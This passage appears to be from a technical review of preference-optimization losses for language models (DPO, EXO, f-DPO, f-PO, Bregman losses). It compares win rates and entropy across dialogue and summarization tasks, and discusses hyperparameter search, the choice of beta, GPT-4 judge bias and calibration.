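| f-DPO | Jensen–Shannon penalty | 52.0 | 70.0 | 2.72 |
| f-DPO | Chi-squared penalty | 53.5 | 72.0 | 2.37 |
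| f-PO | Jeffreys | 51.5 | 68.0 | 2.44 |
| f-PO | Jensen–Shannon | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |
| f-PO | Alpha, $\alpha=0.1$ | 52.0 | 75.5 | 2.30 |
| f-PO | Reverse KL (EXO) | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.32 |
| Bregman | Basu's power | 51.0 | 75.5 | 2.80 |
| Bregman | KLIEP (Basu with $\lambda=0$) | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.90 |
| Bregman | LSIF (Basu with $\lambda=1$) | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.91 |
| Bregman | Scaled Basu | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

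Kim and colleagues conclude that f-DPO and f-PO improve quality but reduce variety, while their own losses improve both. The entropy figures support this for dialogue. All four f-PO losses give lower entropy than DPO, more overlap between responses to the same prompt, and a smaller share of distinct words within a response. The results for f-DPO are mixed, since the chi-squared penalty gives low entropy but less overlap between responses to the same prompt than DPO.

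The win rates are less conclusive. Against the chosen responses, only the KL(reference ‖ policy) penalty differs from DPO by more than 10 points. The policy trained with it is only slightly better than the starting model, and the shape of its margin can explain why. To reach a margin of 5 at $\beta=0.1$ by making only the rejected response less probable, training must lower that response's log-probability by 50 nats under DPO, 18 under the alpha penalty at 0.1, and 3.9 under the KL(reference ‖ policy) penalty. As with SquaredPO, the loss becomes small while the policy has barely changed, so entropy stays high and the win rate stays low.

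The scaled Basu loss, the preferred version of Kim and colleagues, has the highest win rate, but it is the best of eight values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Win rate against chosen | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 48.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 53.5 | +5.0 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | +4.0 |
| 1 | 56.5 | +8.0 |
| 1.2 | 57.0 | +8.5 |
| 1.5 | 53.5 | +5.0 |
| 2 | 47.0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | −2.5 |

The average win rate is 51.8, about 3 points above DPO. If all eight versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still exceed the average by about 7 points. The steady rise and fall suggests that $\lambda$ has some effect, but 57.0 is probably an overestimate. The f-PO losses had no comparable search because they used $\alpha=0.1$ from the original paper.

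The unscaled versions show how much such win rates can vary. At $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the scaled and unscaled losses differ only by constant factors of 4 and 8, respectively. The optimizer, RMSprop, should cancel most of that difference, as Adam does. Yet the scaled versions' win rates were 5 and 6 points higher, differences as large as most of those between divergences. The scale may have affected the results through numerical problems, because training with the unscaled loss failed completely from $\lambda=1.2$ upward.

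Kim and colleagues also combined their loss with f-DPO's margins. This raised the win rate against chosen responses from 52.0 to 55.0 with the Jensen–Shannon penalty, and from 34.5 to 39.5 with the KL(reference ‖ policy) penalty. These results again use well-chosen values of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, both combinations did worse than plain f-DPO.

The trade-off between quality and variety did not reappear in summarization. These experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with $\beta=0.5$ and the variant of each family with the highest win rate in dialogue, except that the Bregman loss used $\lambda=-0.5$.

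| Method | Win rate against chosen | Win rate against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 63.0 | 0.276 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared penalty | 46.0 | 60.5 | 0.258 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 52.5 | 70.5 | 0.302 |
| Bregman, scaled Basu | 61.0 | 71.0 | 0.318 |

Here f-PO beats DPO on both quality and entropy. The Bregman loss has its largest lead over DPO, 14 points, at a value of $\lambda$ that brought no gain in dialogue. Either the best $\lambda$ depends on the task or the win rates are too noisy to identify it.

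The Bregman paper's clearest result on larger models is for Mistral-7B with DPO's own margin, where replacing the DPO loss with the scaled Basu loss raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 19.1. This is the only test above 6 billion parameters in the f-PO and Bregman papers that keeps the reference model in the margin, and so keeps the reward-tilted target. With SimPO's margin, the Mistral-7B score rose from 21.5 to 23.7, which f-PO also reached. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 53.7 to 55.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.5 to 38.0 on Arena-Hard. The Llama gains are close to the error of the benchmarks, and the baseline scores came from the SimPO and f-PO papers.

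### Why EXO's lead over DPO shrank

On HH, EXO's win rate against the chosen responses was 14 points higher than DPO's in the EXO paper (51.0 vs. 37.0), but only one point higher in the shared setup (49.5 vs. 48.5). The gap narrowed mainly because DPO's score rose. In win rate against the starting model, EXO went from 15 points ahead of DPO to one point behind.

The most likely cause is the difference in $\beta$. Ji and colleagues trained both methods at 0.5, while Kim and colleagues used 0.1. On hard labels, EXO behaves like DPO with a smaller $\beta$. When 70 percent of people prefer one response, EXO at 0.5 has the same optimum as DPO at about 0.15. The original experiment thus roughly compared DPO at a large $\beta$ with DPO at a much smaller one. If a $\beta$ of 0.5 keeps DPO too close to the reference model on this dataset, EXO would win easily at that setting, and its lead would vanish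 once DPO also had a small $\beta$.

The alpha results fit this account. At $\alpha=0.1$, the alpha loss shifts the optimum about as much as EXO does. Han and colleagues found that its win rate against the chosen responses on HH was 19 points higher than DPO's when f-PO used $\beta=0.5$, but its lead was 3.5 points in the shared setup.

Other differences could have contributed. Kim and colleagues used a different optimizer, half the learning rate, the whole HH dataset instead of only its helpfulness part, and a sampling temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.8. A sweep of $\beta$ for DPO and EXO in a single setup would separate these causes, but none of the three papers includes one.

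The account also cannot explain the movie-review experiment, where both methods used $\beta = 0.1$ and EXO was ahead at equal distance from the reference model. EXO may therefore have a real advantage when the reward is simple and known, but little or none on HH once $\beta$ is set well for DPO.

### Tuning and the judge

A setting shared between methods may suit one of them better. Ji and colleagues justified their shared settings with a test of EXO alone, on a dialogue task with a reward model. When the part of $\beta$ that tempers the policy was lowered past 0.5, the win rate judged by the reward model kept rising, but the win rate judged by GPT-4 began to fall. They then used the same values for DPO. Sharing a learning rate has a similar problem. In the Pythia experiments, each paper used one rate for all its losses, although the losses weight pairs differently throughout training.

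All three papers also share a weakness in their judge, GPT-4. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for GPT-4's preference for a position, but not for a style. Kim and colleagues publish an example about a police visit, in which GPT-4 was told that a good summary is precise and concise. It preferred the dataset's summary to DPO's because the dataset's was more concise, then preferred the Bregman model's longer summary to the dataset's because the longer one was more detailed.

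A preference for detail could also affect the benchmark results. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Bregman model's answers were about 6 percent longer than SimPO's. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 4.0 points, but by only 2.2 after the correction for length. On HH, GPT-4 compared responses only on helpfulness, so those win rates do not measure harmlessness.

### Distance, diversity and calibration

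Only Ji and colleagues plot the distance from the reference model, and only for movie reviews. For every other task, a higher win rate could come from either a better policy at the same distance or a policy that has moved farther away. This ambiguity matters most for f-PO, because its losses on pairs imply a smaller effective $\beta$ than DPO's.

A policy can move far from the reference model and remain varied, or lose variety while staying fairly close, so entropy is not a substitute for distance. But the entropy figures fit the idea that f-PO's lower diversity in dialogue comes from a stronger tilt. At a preference frequency of 0.7 and with the usual smoothing, the Jensen–Shannon loss has the same optimum as DPO with $\beta$ divided by 1.7. The divisor is 2.0 for Jeffreys, 3.2 for alpha at 0.1 and 3.3 for EXO. The corresponding entropies are 2.53, 2.44, 2.30 and 2.32, so entropy falls as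 the divisor rises, except for a slight increase from alpha to EXO.

If this explanation is right, DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would lose variety in the same way, and the mode-seeking character of the divergences would contribute little to the drop. The summaries are a counterexample, since the Jensen–Shannon loss gave higher entropy than DPO there. Five losses on one dataset are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

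None of the three papers measures calibration. Ji and colleagues come closest to measuring how well a policy matches the target. Their appendix repeats the plot of the EXO and DPO policies against the target for more movie-review prompts, and EXO again follows the target more closely than DPO does among probable responses. Kim and colleagues plot the margins of their trained models. Larger values of $\lambda$ spread the margins more widely, so the implied preferences become more extreme. The researchers did not compare these preferences with how often people chose each response, so it is unknown whether they also become less accurate.
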